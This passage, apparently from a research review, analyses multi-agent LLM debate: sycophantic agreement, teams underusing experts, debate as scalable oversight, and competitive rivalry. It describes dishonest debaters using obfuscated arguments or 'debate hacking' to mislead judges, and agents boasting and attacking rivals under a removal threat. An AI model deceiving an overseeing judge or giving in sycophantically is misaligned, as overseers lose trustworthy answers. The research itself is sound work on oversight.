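| Two Llama | 85.0 | 83.7 | 86.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 | 62.1 |
| Qwen and Llama | 85.5 | 81.0 | 80.4 | 66.5 | 65.8 | 55.3 |
| Three Qwen | 85.5 | 85.6 | 43.4 | 66.5 | 72.1 | 31.7 |
| Three Llama | 85.0 | 84.5 | 49.4 | 62.9 | 65.2 | 36.6 |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 85.5 | 85.9 | 43.3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 27.5 |
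| One Qwen, two Llama | 85.5 | 84.9 | 51.6 | 66.5 | 70.4 | 33.3 |

Debate did worse than a single agent in seven of the 14 comparisons, including all three two-agent groups on CommonsenseQA. Groups of three collapsed much less often. Yao and colleagues take this as a sign that larger groups resist sycophancy better. A simpler explanation is that when three agents disagree, two of them may be right, and following the majority then leads to the right answer, whereas when two agents disagree, a right agent never has another agent agreeing with it.

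### What the collapse rate counts

Suppose 40 three-agent debates start in positive disagreement and 15 end with all three agents right. The other 25 count as collapsed, so the collapse rate is 62.5%. But if two of the three agents are right at the end of 9 of those 25 debates, a majority vote still gets those 9 right, and the group answers 24 of the 40 questions correctly.

The rate also doesn't distinguish agents that give in from agents that refuse to change their answers. Two agents that never change their answers would have a collapse rate of 100% without any sycophancy. This behavior is plausible, given how rarely Qian saw committee members switch options. Two agents that always adopt each other's last answer would also have a rate of 100%, because they would swap answers every round and never agree. Such swapping may be why Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang found in *CONSENSAGENT* that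 sycophancy adds rounds to a debate, while Yao and colleagues describe it as ending debates too early.

A collapse rate can be high even when most debates don't fail. Yao and colleagues report that about 10% of cases collapsed in two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro. With collapse rates of about 62%, the 10% makes sense only as a share of all debates, which implies that roughly 16% of debates started with a right answer in dispute.

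Two further measures track sycophancy more closely. The negative agreement rate is meant to show how often an agent abandons a correct answer during a disagreement, but its formula counts rounds after which no agent is correct. With two agents, this means that the correct one gave up its answer. In a larger group, the formula misses an agent that gives up a correct answer if another agent remains correct. For the sycophancy score, GPT-5-mini reads the exchange and rates an agent from 0 for independent reasoning to 100 for pure echo.

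The two measures had a correlation of 0.90 across the CommonsenseQA settings. Yao and colleagues conclude that agents usually lose right answers through superficial agreement. The correlation is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because GPT-5-mini did the scoring with instructions to look for agents that changed their responses to match others. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one therefore tends to raise both measures, whatever made it switch.

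### Peacemakers and troublemakers

Yao and colleagues also varied sycophancy directly, with eight system prompts. At level 1, the "troublemaker" puts accuracy first, even if that means disagreeing. At level 5, the agent looks for common ground and encourages the others' ideas. At level 8, the "peacemaker" tries above all to please the other agents and may sacrifice accuracy. The higher levels raise the agreement weight s in the earlier model. The troublemaker is much milder than the devil in Multi-Persona, because its prompt does not require it to contradict anyone.

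Yao and colleagues tried every pairing of the eight levels and the default prompt. The worst pairings were usually very agreeable. The best were less agreeable overall, but generally combined a peacemaker with a troublemaker, and they recommend such mixtures. They argue that some agreeableness keeps a debate steerable, since an agent has to be willing to accept a right answer.

The gains from mixing were small. Two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% on CommonsenseQA, depending on the pairing, against 83.6% with the default prompt. The best of 45 pairings beat the default by about three questions out of 1,221, a gain that could be luck because the pairing was selected on the same questions. When Qwen debated Llama, accuracy ranged from 79.0% to 82.1%, and the best pairing was two troublemakers. In three-agent debates with one Llama and two Qwen agents, however, the best group combined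 a peacemaker with troublemakers. The experiments support avoiding all-peacemaker groups more strongly than they support any particular mixture.

Sycophancy scores were lowest in the first round and rose later, so Yao and colleagues advise stopping after two or three rounds. Du and colleagues had found that arithmetic accuracy kept improving for up to four rounds. The difference may arise because agents can check a peer's arithmetic by redoing it but have less to check in an answer to a commonsense question.

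Adding a judge to choose between the two Qwen agents' final answers raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 83.6% to 86.7%. Prompting the judge to be more agreeable or less agreeable made little difference.

### Being asked again

An agent that changes its answer after reading a peer's might have changed it anyway. Yao and colleagues did not control for this, but Hao and colleagues did by also having agents answer again alone. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On 1,040 questions where the copies disagreed, each copy answered again under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing the others' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning.

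Working alone, the copies changed 37.0% of their answers. Among the answers that stayed the same in this control, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the copy saw only what the peers had chosen. These 960 changes were of three kinds:

- 349 went from wrong to right.
- 295 went from right to wrong.
- 316 went from one wrong answer to another.

Counting every change as conformity would therefore have greatly exaggerated the peers' influence. How often a model changes its answers without seeing any peers depends on the model and the prompt. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers in this control condition, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. In a separate test on science questions, GPT-4o changed its answers about twice as often when asked to reconsider as when asked to answer again.

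Longer prompts can also confuse a model, regardless of what its peers write. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested teams of ten identical small models on mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. Some teams read their peers' solutions, some revised alone, and some read solutions to unrelated problems. Qwen2.5-7B got 58.8% right after reading its peers' solutions and 63.2% after reading the unrelated ones. Ministral-3-8B got 20.7% right after reading its peers' solutions and 48.3% when revising alone.

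Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers during debate, but they were not simply giving in to the group. Sycophancy should bring agreement, and agreement within the team was lower after debate (42.3%) than after the agents revised alone (55.2%). In a transcript, the loss of right answers after contact with peers would still resemble sycophancy.

### Following the majority

In other experiments, agents did move towards the most popular answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested three models with roughly 8–10 billion parameters, having three copies of the same model debate each other. When the copies started out split two to one and later all agreed, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases. Debating copies also agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often than copies that reconsidered alone, by 3.1–7.4 percentage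 points depending on the model.

Such agreement gives a user less assurance than it seems to. Batra and colleagues calculate how many independent voters three agents are worth from ρ, the correlation between their being right or wrong:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

The three agents count as three voters if they err independently (ρ = 0) and as one if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where they initially disagreed, they counted as only 1.02–1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate, compared with 1.70–2.10 after twelve rounds of reconsidering alone. A family that hears three agents recommend the same flight after a long discussion therefore learns little more than it would from one agent.

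An agent that knows nothing about its peers except their answers has some reason to side with the majority if the peers reached those answers separately. After a round of discussion, the answers are no longer independent, and the agent may be counting one opinion several times.

Agents can also give up right answers in groups where stronger models outnumber weaker ones. Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) that accuracy in such groups could fall as debates went on. A majority of strong models does not guarantee that most of the group's answers to a given question are right.

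### Reasonable deference

An agent that is unsure of its answer has good reason to take another view seriously. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a model's yielding depends on its uncertainty. They asked seven models the same question 50 or 100 times and treated a model as certain if it always chose the same option. A simulated user then suggested a new option, which was always wrong.

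On economics questions, Llama 3.3 70B, which Yao and colleagues used in their debates, accepted the suggestion in 7.0% of cases when it was certain and 77.2% when it was not. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 5.5% and 21.9%. Guo and colleagues call yielding when certain "pure sycophancy" and yielding when uncertain uncertainty-driven conformity. Most of the models showed both.

In this experiment a user applied the pressure, and models may respond differently to other agents. The experiment is still relevant to the collapse rate, which covers only disagreements. Copies of the same model disagree mainly on questions where that model is unsure, so the rate is measured on the cases where an agent has most reason to yield.

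Batra and colleagues found other signs that agents respond to evidence. In Qwen3.5-9B, a peer's reasoning accounted for 69% of its message's influence, and the answer alone accounted for the rest. All three of their models gave more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its status. A peer described as a professor with a poor record on similar questions had less influence than a peer with no description.

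An agent's written explanation for changing its answer is a poor guide to why it changed. Batra and colleagues interrupted agents that were about to change their answers and made them choose after reading the discussion but before writing any reasoning. In 65.4% of these cases, Qwen already chose the answer it would later give, compared with 22.3% when it reconsidered alone. Much of the reasoning that followed may have justified a choice the model had already made, which makes any sycophancy score based on reading transcripts less reliable. This result doesn't show that the agent gave in without good reason, since an argument can persuade an agent as it reads.

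### The search for harmony

Du and colleagues suggested that models may be agreeable because developers train them on human ratings, which tend to reward pleasant answers. In *Not Just RLHF*, Kumarappan and Mujoo compared such models with their base models, which have not had this training. Base models from four families gave up right answers in the same way, and the later training made the problem somewhat less severe. Training on human ratings therefore cannot be the whole explanation. A base model has learned to continue text, and it may repeat an answer simply because that answer appears several times in its prompt.

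Agents can also defer to someone outside the group. In *Too Polite to Disagree*, Kasprova, Parulekar and colleagues (2026) had six models discuss a user's wrong answer to an exam question over several rounds. In some discussions, each agent also saw a ranking of how readily its peers agreed with users. The most effective ranking raised the accuracy of the final majority by 10.5 percentage points. Because the user was always wrong, the experiment could not test whether the rankings would also make agents reject a user who was right.

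A preference for harmony is one of several causes, and researchers have isolated it less well than the others. The clearest evidence comes from the peacemaker prompts, which explicitly instruct models to seek harmony. Models will give up accuracy for agreement when told to, but these results don't show how often they do so unprompted.

### Teams that do worse than their expert

Agents sometimes defer too little to the one that knows most. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) borrowed three exercises from research on human teams for *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*. In two, a team ranks 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire on a yacht. In the third, it ranks four candidates for student president. Teams of four agents, drawn from Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini, talked for four rounds. One agent in each team had information pointing to the correct ranking.

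The table shows how much larger the team's ranking error was than the expert's error when working alone.

| Exercise | Team not told who the expert is | Team told |
|---|---|---|
| Moon | 78.7% | 81.8% |
| Yacht | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| Student president | 98.7% | 73.5% |

Identifying the expert made little difference in the two survival exercises. The other agents often treated the expert's view as one opinion among several and looked for a middle position. In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the crew was on the sunlit side and their suits controlled temperature. Another agent acknowledged the argument but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise.

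Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to their expert, with correlations of 0.55 in the Moon exercise and 0.69 in the student election. Errors were smaller when members deferred to the expert and larger when the expert conceded to the others. The pattern in the yacht exercise was similar but not statistically significant. Errors relative to the expert also grew as teams expanded from two to four and eight agents, since each additional agent added another opinion to the average.

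The agents' habit of averaging opinions dilutes good ones, but it also protected teams from sabotage by diluting bad ones. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to ruin the result, performance fell very little.

Pappu and colleagues then tested teams of different and mostly stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 questions from each of five benchmarks. They report that teams fell 6.3–41.1% short of their expert. The "expert" is whichever agent is right on a given question, which nobody knows in advance. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, at least one agent was right 47.5% of the time and the team 28.0%, a shortfall of (47.5 − 28.0) / 47.5, or 41.1%. The best single model scored 29.0%.

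| Benchmark | Best single model | Team | Team told whom to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0 | 76.0 | 83.0 |
| SimpleQA | 52.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0 | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| MATH-500 | 73.5 | 63.0 | 75.0 |

Teams scored slightly below the best single model on four benchmarks and clearly below it on MATH-500. When told which agent to trust on each question, they beat that model on four of the five benchmarks. This contradicts the broader claim that teams cannot use an expert they know about, although they still scored lower than they would have by always deferring to the named agent. However, the hints came from the answer key, so a team would not have them for a new question.

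### The case for yielding

Any remedy for sycophantic agreement that makes agents less willing to change their answers will prevent some errors, but it will also make agents reject some correct answers from their peers.

Hao and colleagues compared helpful and harmful yielding to peers, adjusting for how many peers supported the agent's first answer. When at least one peer was right, agents that had started wrong adopted a right answer in 33.1% of cases after seeing only the peers' answers. Agents that had started right switched to a wrong answer in 24.4% of cases. When agents also saw the peers' reasoning, these rates rose to 40.4% and 32.1%. Yielding was beneficial on balance, but about half of the agents that started wrong and kept their answer when asked again without peer input had no peer with a right answer.

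These individual corrections did not improve the group's decision. On the disputed questions, agents answered correctly 42.2% of the time when they reconsidered alone and 45.9% of the time when they read their peers' reasoning. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was 77.35% accurate in both cases. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading peers' reasoning corrected 107 wrong majority answers and made 107 correct ones wrong.

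Hao and colleagues also tried discouraging agents from adopting their peers' answers, without using information about which answers were right. This blocked both helpful and harmful changes and did not detectably improve accuracy. To do better, agents need a way to tell which peers are right, such as a reliable track record or an argument they can check.

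## Adversarial critique before a judge

Instead of leaving agents to agree among themselves, a developer can make them argue for different answers and let a judge choose. A debate with assigned sides usually works as follows:

1. Each of two agents receives a different answer to defend.
2. Each writes an argument for its answer.
3. Each reads the other's argument and attacks it, for a fixed number of rounds.
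4. A judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Neither agent may concede, so the debate cannot end in sycophantic agreement. In the flight example, an agent must keep defending its itinerary after the other points out the missing baggage fee, and the judge must notice that the defending agent has no good reply.

Researchers use this design for two purposes. One is to get better answers, which was the aim of Liang, He and colleagues (2023) in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. Their agents argue "in the state of tit for tat" while a judge manages the debate, a description quoted by Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, a survey of 141 studies. Smit and colleagues tested Liang and He's design under the name Multi-Persona, with an angel and a devil. The design serves this purpose if the final answer is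 better than the one a model would give alone.

*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to help people supervise models more capable than themselves, a problem known as scalable oversight. The design succeeds if a judge who could not have solved the problem alone picks the true answer. A debate may meet one standard by greatly improving a weak judge's accuracy, yet fail another by leaving the judge less accurate than the debaters.

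### Why the debaters compete

The 2018 proposal is zero-sum, so neither debater earns a reward just because the final answer is right. The reward depends on the truth only through the judge's decision.

Let q be the probability that the judge sides with the debater defending the true answer, and let a win pay 1 and a loss −1. The honest debater can expect

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

and its opponent can expect the negative of that. If q is 0.7, honesty pays 0.4 and lying pays −0.4, so a model that may choose its own answer, and is trained on these rewards, has reason to choose the true one. If q is below 1/2, the same training teaches it to lie.

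A false answer has a flaw somewhere, and the opposing debater is rewarded for finding it and showing it to the judge. The proposal therefore depends on lies being harder to defend than to refute, which Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call its central insight in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. It also assumes that the debaters do not collude.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code change too long for a person to review. One debater writes the code. The other claims that a function returns a wrong value, then that one step in it is at fault, and finally that the step relies on a library whose installed version behaves differently from its documentation. The judge only has to check the version number.

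Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can check only short computations could decide problems that would take far longer to solve. But *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) points out that the original theory assumed an honest debater could carry out an exponential number of steps, which can be too much to demand.

Most experiments assign each agent a side, so they measure q but not honesty. If an agent is required to defend a wrong answer, researchers can't tell what it would have said given the choice.

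### The first tests with weaker judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had judges choose between two answers to questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges were right 76% of the time after reading a debate and 48% without one, and human judges were right 88% and 60% of the time. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

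*On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. According to Qian's summary, debate beat direct answering when the debaters could see an article that the judge could not, but results were mixed on other tasks, and extra rounds brought no significant benefit. *FindTheFlaws* (2025), a collection of solutions with marked errors, cites both experiments as evidence that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser assigned a right or wrong answer at random, and that they did better when the debaters were more capable. The single adviser is a weak baseline because on average it argues for the wrong answer half the time.

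Hiding the text makes the judge's task easier than real oversight. Quotations can tell the judge what a hidden passage contains, but seeing more of a proof does little to help a judge who is unable to follow it. Jiang and colleagues make this objection and note that debate can do worse than direct answering once the judge has the same material as the debaters.

Khan and colleagues' finding about persuasion is also narrow, because more persuasive debaters help only if persuasiveness strengthens the case for true answers more than for false ones. Jiang and colleagues cite other work in which models argued better for what they already believed, or refused to defend wrong answers. Either tendency would raise q in an experiment, because the debater with the false answer would argue badly, but it wouldn't protect a judge from a capable debater that believes something false.

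### Flaws that nobody can find

Beth Barnes described a more basic problem, the obfuscated argument, in 2020 after it arose in debates between people. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into parts so that at least one must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Suppose N is the product of two very large primes and a debater claims that N is prime. The debater divides the numbers between 1 and N into ten ranges and asserts that none contains a factor. Both debaters can use the Miller–Rabin test, a fast procedure, to learn that N is not prime, so they know that some range contains a factor. But there is no known efficient way to find it. The honest debater has to guess which range to challenge, and after each guess the opponent can divide that range into ten more, so the honest debater can lose despite knowing that the claim is false.

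*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) makes avoiding such arguments one of the conditions under which a developer could argue that a model trained through debate is safe. Doubly-efficient debate avoids these arguments by making a debater write out the entire argument in a form that people can check. For the computer program, that would mean documenting how and why every part works, which gives up the advantage of examining only one disputed step.

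### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different remedy, in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One agent, the prover, makes the argument, and the other, the estimator, only states probabilities:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator states how likely the claim is to be true.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
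3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover gains if the new probabilities contradict the old one in the direction it named, and loses if they contradict it in the other direction. The estimator gets the opposite reward.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and steps 2–4 repeat for it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

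Leaving aside a weight that grows each round, the prover's reward is

d · (z − p)

Here p is the estimator's probability, z is 1 if the claim turns out true and 0 if not, and d is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right".

Take ten subclaims of which exactly one is false, with neither agent knowing which. The estimator can say that all ten being true has probability 0 and that each one has probability 0.9. These figures are consistent. If the prover picks a subclaim and says that 0.9 is too low, it can expect

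0.9 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9) = 0

Answering "too high" also gives the prover no reward on average. The prover gains only if it has better information than the estimator about where the flaw is, so it can no longer win with an obfuscated argument.

The same tactic can defeat an honest prover. If all ten subclaims are true, the estimator can give each of them 0.9 and the whole argument 0, and the prover gains only 0.1 by exposing the error in any one estimate. The theory therefore requires the argument to be stable, meaning that if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim is wrong with probability at most ρε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument.

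An argument with ten steps that must all hold has ρ = 10, because ten separate 10% risks can add up to certain failure. An argument from accumulated evidence is more stable. Suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ = 4. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round so that an honest prover can recover its earlier losses.

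Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can correctly answer every part of it. An estimator with comparable computing power can keep a dishonest prover's reward low even when the argument is unstable. The protocol therefore rejects some true claims to avoid accepting false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem caused by the first version's definition of stability.

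In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a shorter account of the work, Barnes called the work impressive but said it did not solve the original examples of obfuscation. Barnes had wanted a way to tell fragile honest arguments from dishonest ones, and the protocol rejects both. A mathematical proof is fragile in this sense because every step has to be right. How much the protocol helps depends on how many important truths have stable arguments, which nobody has measured. In the same discussion, Irving said that the estimator must know roughly what the prover knows, because a much stronger prover could hide a flaw from it.

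Training also may not find the honest strategy. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. A larger model stood in for the human judge. The agents exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of becoming truthful.

This was a weak test of the theory. Before training, the small model sometimes failed to state a valid probability. Guan and Hou trained the estimator to match the larger model's verdicts rather than training it on the opposite of the prover's reward. They represented stability by repeating the final check and taking a majority vote, which makes the check more reliable but doesn't make a fragile argument more stable.

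### Competing and collaborating to find errors

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) compare the two modes directly in *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*. Their debaters had to decide whether a response from GPT-4 contained an error. Depending on the task, GPT-4 had written a mathematics problem to meet a list of requirements, checked claims against evidence, or judged whether a question could be answered.

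In the competitive protocol, CopMAD, the debaters defended opposite verdicts for two rounds and tried to win over the judge. Chen and colleagues adapted it from Kenton and colleagues. Their collaborative protocol, ColMAD, works as follows:

1. Two models judge the response separately. If they agree, their verdict is final and there is no debate.
2. If they disagree, each receives a verdict to defend, with instructions to seek the truth together, look for what the other missed and adopt its valid points.
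3. Each lists tests that would settle the matter and applies them to both sides. It also quotes the requirements, names a possible weakness in its own case and states its confidence. A program checks that the quotations are exact.
4. After two rounds the judge, which is the same model as the first debater, decides.

Chen and colleagues use the term "debate hacking" for attempts to win that mislead the judge. They saw debaters misread the task's requirements, overstate their confidence and turn to side issues. In one case, a debater dismissed the cost of a scooter, a required detail, as unnecessary.

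The table gives F1 scores averaged over the three tasks. F1 combines the share of reported errors that are real with the share of real errors that a system reports, and a perfect score is 100. The "coin toss" system keeps the two models' verdict when they agree and picks one of their two verdicts at random when they disagree.

| Debaters (the first also judges) | Better model alone | Coin toss | Competitive | Collaborative |
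|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B | 74.9 | 74.3 | 61.1 | 76.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o-mini | 74.9 | 74.3 | 73.4 | 76.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 75.6 | 32.3 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 75.7 | 59.9 | 78.0 |
| QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 | 75.4 | 73.7 | 51.8 | 80.0 |

Collaboration beat competition in every pair, but the rules about when to debate explain part of the gap. In the mathematics task, 87 of the 140 responses contained an error. The published scores imply that GPT-4o-mini caught 85 of these on its own and DeepSeek-R1 caught 74, so at least 72 were caught by both. After the two models debated competitively, the judge reported only 30. The competitive protocol must have debated cases on which both models already agreed and overturned at least 42 correct verdicts. ColMAD would have accepted those verdicts without a debate.

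Reopening such cases also encourages debate hacking, because an agent that must defend a plainly wrong response has few honest arguments to make.

The coin toss is a fairer comparison because it also keeps shared verdicts. Collaborative debate beat it by 1.2–6.5 points for all eight pairs that Chen and colleagues tested, so the discussions helped settle disagreements.

Neither system was clearly useful as a detector. About 62% of the responses contained errors, so labeling every response wrong would score 76.8 on F1, and only two of the eight collaborative pairs did better. Chen and colleagues prefer F2, which gives more weight to catching errors. Labeling every response wrong would score 89.2 on F2, while the best collaborative pair scored 86.3.

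In later tests, Chen and colleagues removed the quotations, confidence statements and self-criticism from the collaborative prompt, and the average F2 score fell only from 86.3 to 85.6. They compare this with a competitive score of 57.3, but that score comes from debates judged by GPT-4o-mini. The other figures in the test match those for debates judged by Llama, in which the competitive protocol scored 80.2. Under either protocol, two copies of GPT-4o-mini did worse than one alone, which suggests that the gain depends on differences in the debaters' knowledge.

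A proof accompanies the experiments and rests on two assumptions. The first is that dishonest competitors can argue equally well for either verdict, so their messages give an ideal judge no new information and the judge does best to ignore them. The second is that collaborators help the judge, so their messages can only improve its decision. The first assumption contradicts the claim Irving, Christiano and Amodei relied on, that lies are harder to defend than to refute. The proof therefore shows what follows if that claim is false, without providing evidence that it is.

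### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang and colleagues went further and let the debaters concede. They used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two expert models disagreed and one was right. In their protocol, disagreement resolution, each expert read the other's argument, looked for the point the disagreement depended on, and kept its answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns. In the debate condition, each expert had to defend its first answer throughout. In a third condition, the judge read independent advice from each expert. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over two weak judges and three sets of questions.

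| Experts | Judge alone | Better expert alone | Independent advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2 | 64.4 | 59.3 | 52.2 | 56.5 |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9 | 64.9 | 54.6 | 46.3 | 67.6 |
| Average | 19.6 | 64.6 | 57.0 | 49.2 | 62.1 |

Debate raised the judges' accuracy far above their unaided level, but choosing between the experts' answers at random would have scored 50%. Disagreement resolution did better on average, though slightly worse than always trusting the stronger expert. With GPT-4o and Claude, independent advice beat both forms of discussion.

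The judges contributed little to these results. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted their agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The protocol therefore mostly measures whether two experts can settle a dispute correctly. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge almost never rejects it. GPT-4o adopted the other expert's answer in 86.4% of its recorded turns, and in more than a third of its turns it switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

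The judge's ability changed which protocol worked better. With GPT-4o and Claude as experts, disagreement resolution beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges, but debate led by 3.7 and 2.8 points for the two stronger groups. Adversarial argument may suit judges who can already follow most of it, which would make it less useful for supervising models far more capable than the judge.

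### Assigned critics and sincere dissenters

An agent can look for faults without being rewarded for winning. In ColMAD, each debater still had to defend a side and find what the other had missed, but its instructions were cooperative. Neither protocol rewarded the debaters, so the experiment compared two task descriptions, not two rewards. It shows that describing the job is enough to get useful criticism from models that follow instructions.

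The cost of criticism depends on how often the first answer is already right. Let a be that probability, h the chance that an attack turns a wrong answer into a right one, and f the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. The attack changes accuracy by

(1 − a) · h − a · f

Suppose a critic corrects half of all wrong answers. If the first answers are right 60% of the time, the critic helps as long as it makes fewer than a third of the right ones wrong. If they are right 90% of the time, that limit falls to about 6%. A devil's advocate that attacks everything therefore does more harm as models improve. Criticism makes more sense where two agents have separately reached different answers, since at least one of them is wrong.

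In such disagreements the dissenter is also sincere, whereas an assigned devil's advocate may have to attack an answer it has no reason to doubt. No experiment here compared sincere and assigned dissenters on the same questions. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose experts all began with sincere disagreements. Judges did 7.8 points better on average when the experts gave their views independently than when they had to attack each other and could not concede. These conditions differ in both sincerity and contact between the experts, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

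Cooperative instructions also depend on the agents following them. Jiang and colleagues state this assumption and expect both of their protocols to be vulnerable to a dishonest model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate for models that may not be honest. Asking such a model to cooperate gives it no new incentive to reveal its errors, while an opponent trained on opposed rewards at least has an incentive to look for them.

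## Rivalry between agents that share a task

Several agents can compete to answer one question without being assigned sides. Each can propose any answer, but only one agent can win. In the flight example, an agent that reads its rival's cheaper itinerary can copy it, improve on it or attack it. The agent gains nothing by helping its rival, because the two cannot share the win.

### The Hunger Game Debate

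Ma and colleagues tested this arrangement with the survival prompt, which describes a zero-sum game with one winner and includes a threat to remove the loser. An agent wins only if an evaluator adopts its proposal. The agents had neutral names such as "Agent A" and no assigned personalities. In each round, they all read the earlier proposals and then wrote new ones simultaneously.

The small group consisted of Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. The large group had ten agents, drawn from the top of LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in August 2025. The groups worked on three tasks:

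- BrowseComp-Plus: find the answer to a difficult search question.
- Researchy Questions: write a research proposal on an open-ended question.
- Persuasion: write a short essay defending a position on a social issue.

On BrowseComp-Plus, accuracy is the share of responses that contain the right answer. The other tasks have no single right answer, so a model extracted the factual claims from each response, compared them with Google search results and rated each claim 0, 0.5 or 1. The factuality score is the average of these ratings. Topic shift is the share of cases in which responses drifted off topic over the rounds.

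Another model scored boasting, alarmist language, attacks on opponents and sycophancy from 0 to 4 each, and the over-competition score is the average of the four. In the flight example, an agent might call its itinerary unbeatable, warn the family that waiting an hour will ruin their holiday, and call its rival incompetent.

The table gives the results for four agents.

| Task and measure | Ordinary debate | Survival prompt | Survival prompt and fair judge |
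|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Topic shift | 14.7% | 30.0% | 0% |
| Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Research questions: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Topic shift | 25.4% | 17.5% | 5.4% |
| Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasion: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Topic shift | 14.7% | 80.7% | 9.1% |
| Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

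Accuracy falls only slightly, by four right answers per hundred, while factuality falls much more. Ma and colleagues conclude that rivalry does more damage on subjective tasks, where the agents have no right answer to converge on. The form may also matter, since an essay or proposal gives an agent more room to boast than a short factual answer does.

The ten-agent groups had somewhat lower over-competition scores than the four-agent groups: 0.11 on BrowseComp-Plus, 0.89 on research questions and 0.92 on persuasion. The results include no ordinary debate among ten agents, so they cannot show how much the survival prompt changed the larger groups.

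### How the agents competed

The average hides differences between the four behaviours, as the separate scores for four agents show.

| Behaviour | Persuasion: ordinary | Persuasion: survival prompt | Research: ordinary | Research: survival prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boasting | 0.50 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 2.62 |
| Alarmist language | 0.24 | 1.62 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Attacks on opponents | 0.14 | 1.17 | 0.06 | 1.59 |
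| Sycophancy | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

One agent dismissed the others' plans for limiting surveillance as "surrender documents dressed in reformist rhetoric". Another promised privacy software that would make any application ten times faster. A search is unlikely to confirm such a boast, so boasting probably caused part of the fall in factuality.

Alarmist language rose sharply only in the persuasive essays, a genre prone to it. Sycophancy fell slightly on all three tasks. This is consistent with competition making agents less willing to defer, but the sycophancy scores started close to zero.

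The attack scores may overstate hostility, because the scoring model was instructed to count both personal insults and language that treats an opponent's ideas as "incomplete or inferior". An agent that politely points out a gap in a rival's proposal could therefore score as aggressive. Agents clearly criticized one another more under the survival prompt, but the scores don't measure how much of that criticism was useful.

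Some models competed harder than others. In the four-agent group, Claude Opus 4 used the most alarmist language, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 boasted most. In the larger group, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most competitive and ChatGPT-4o the least. GPT-5 was fairly restrained despite ranking second on LMArena, so more capable models are not necessarily more competitive.

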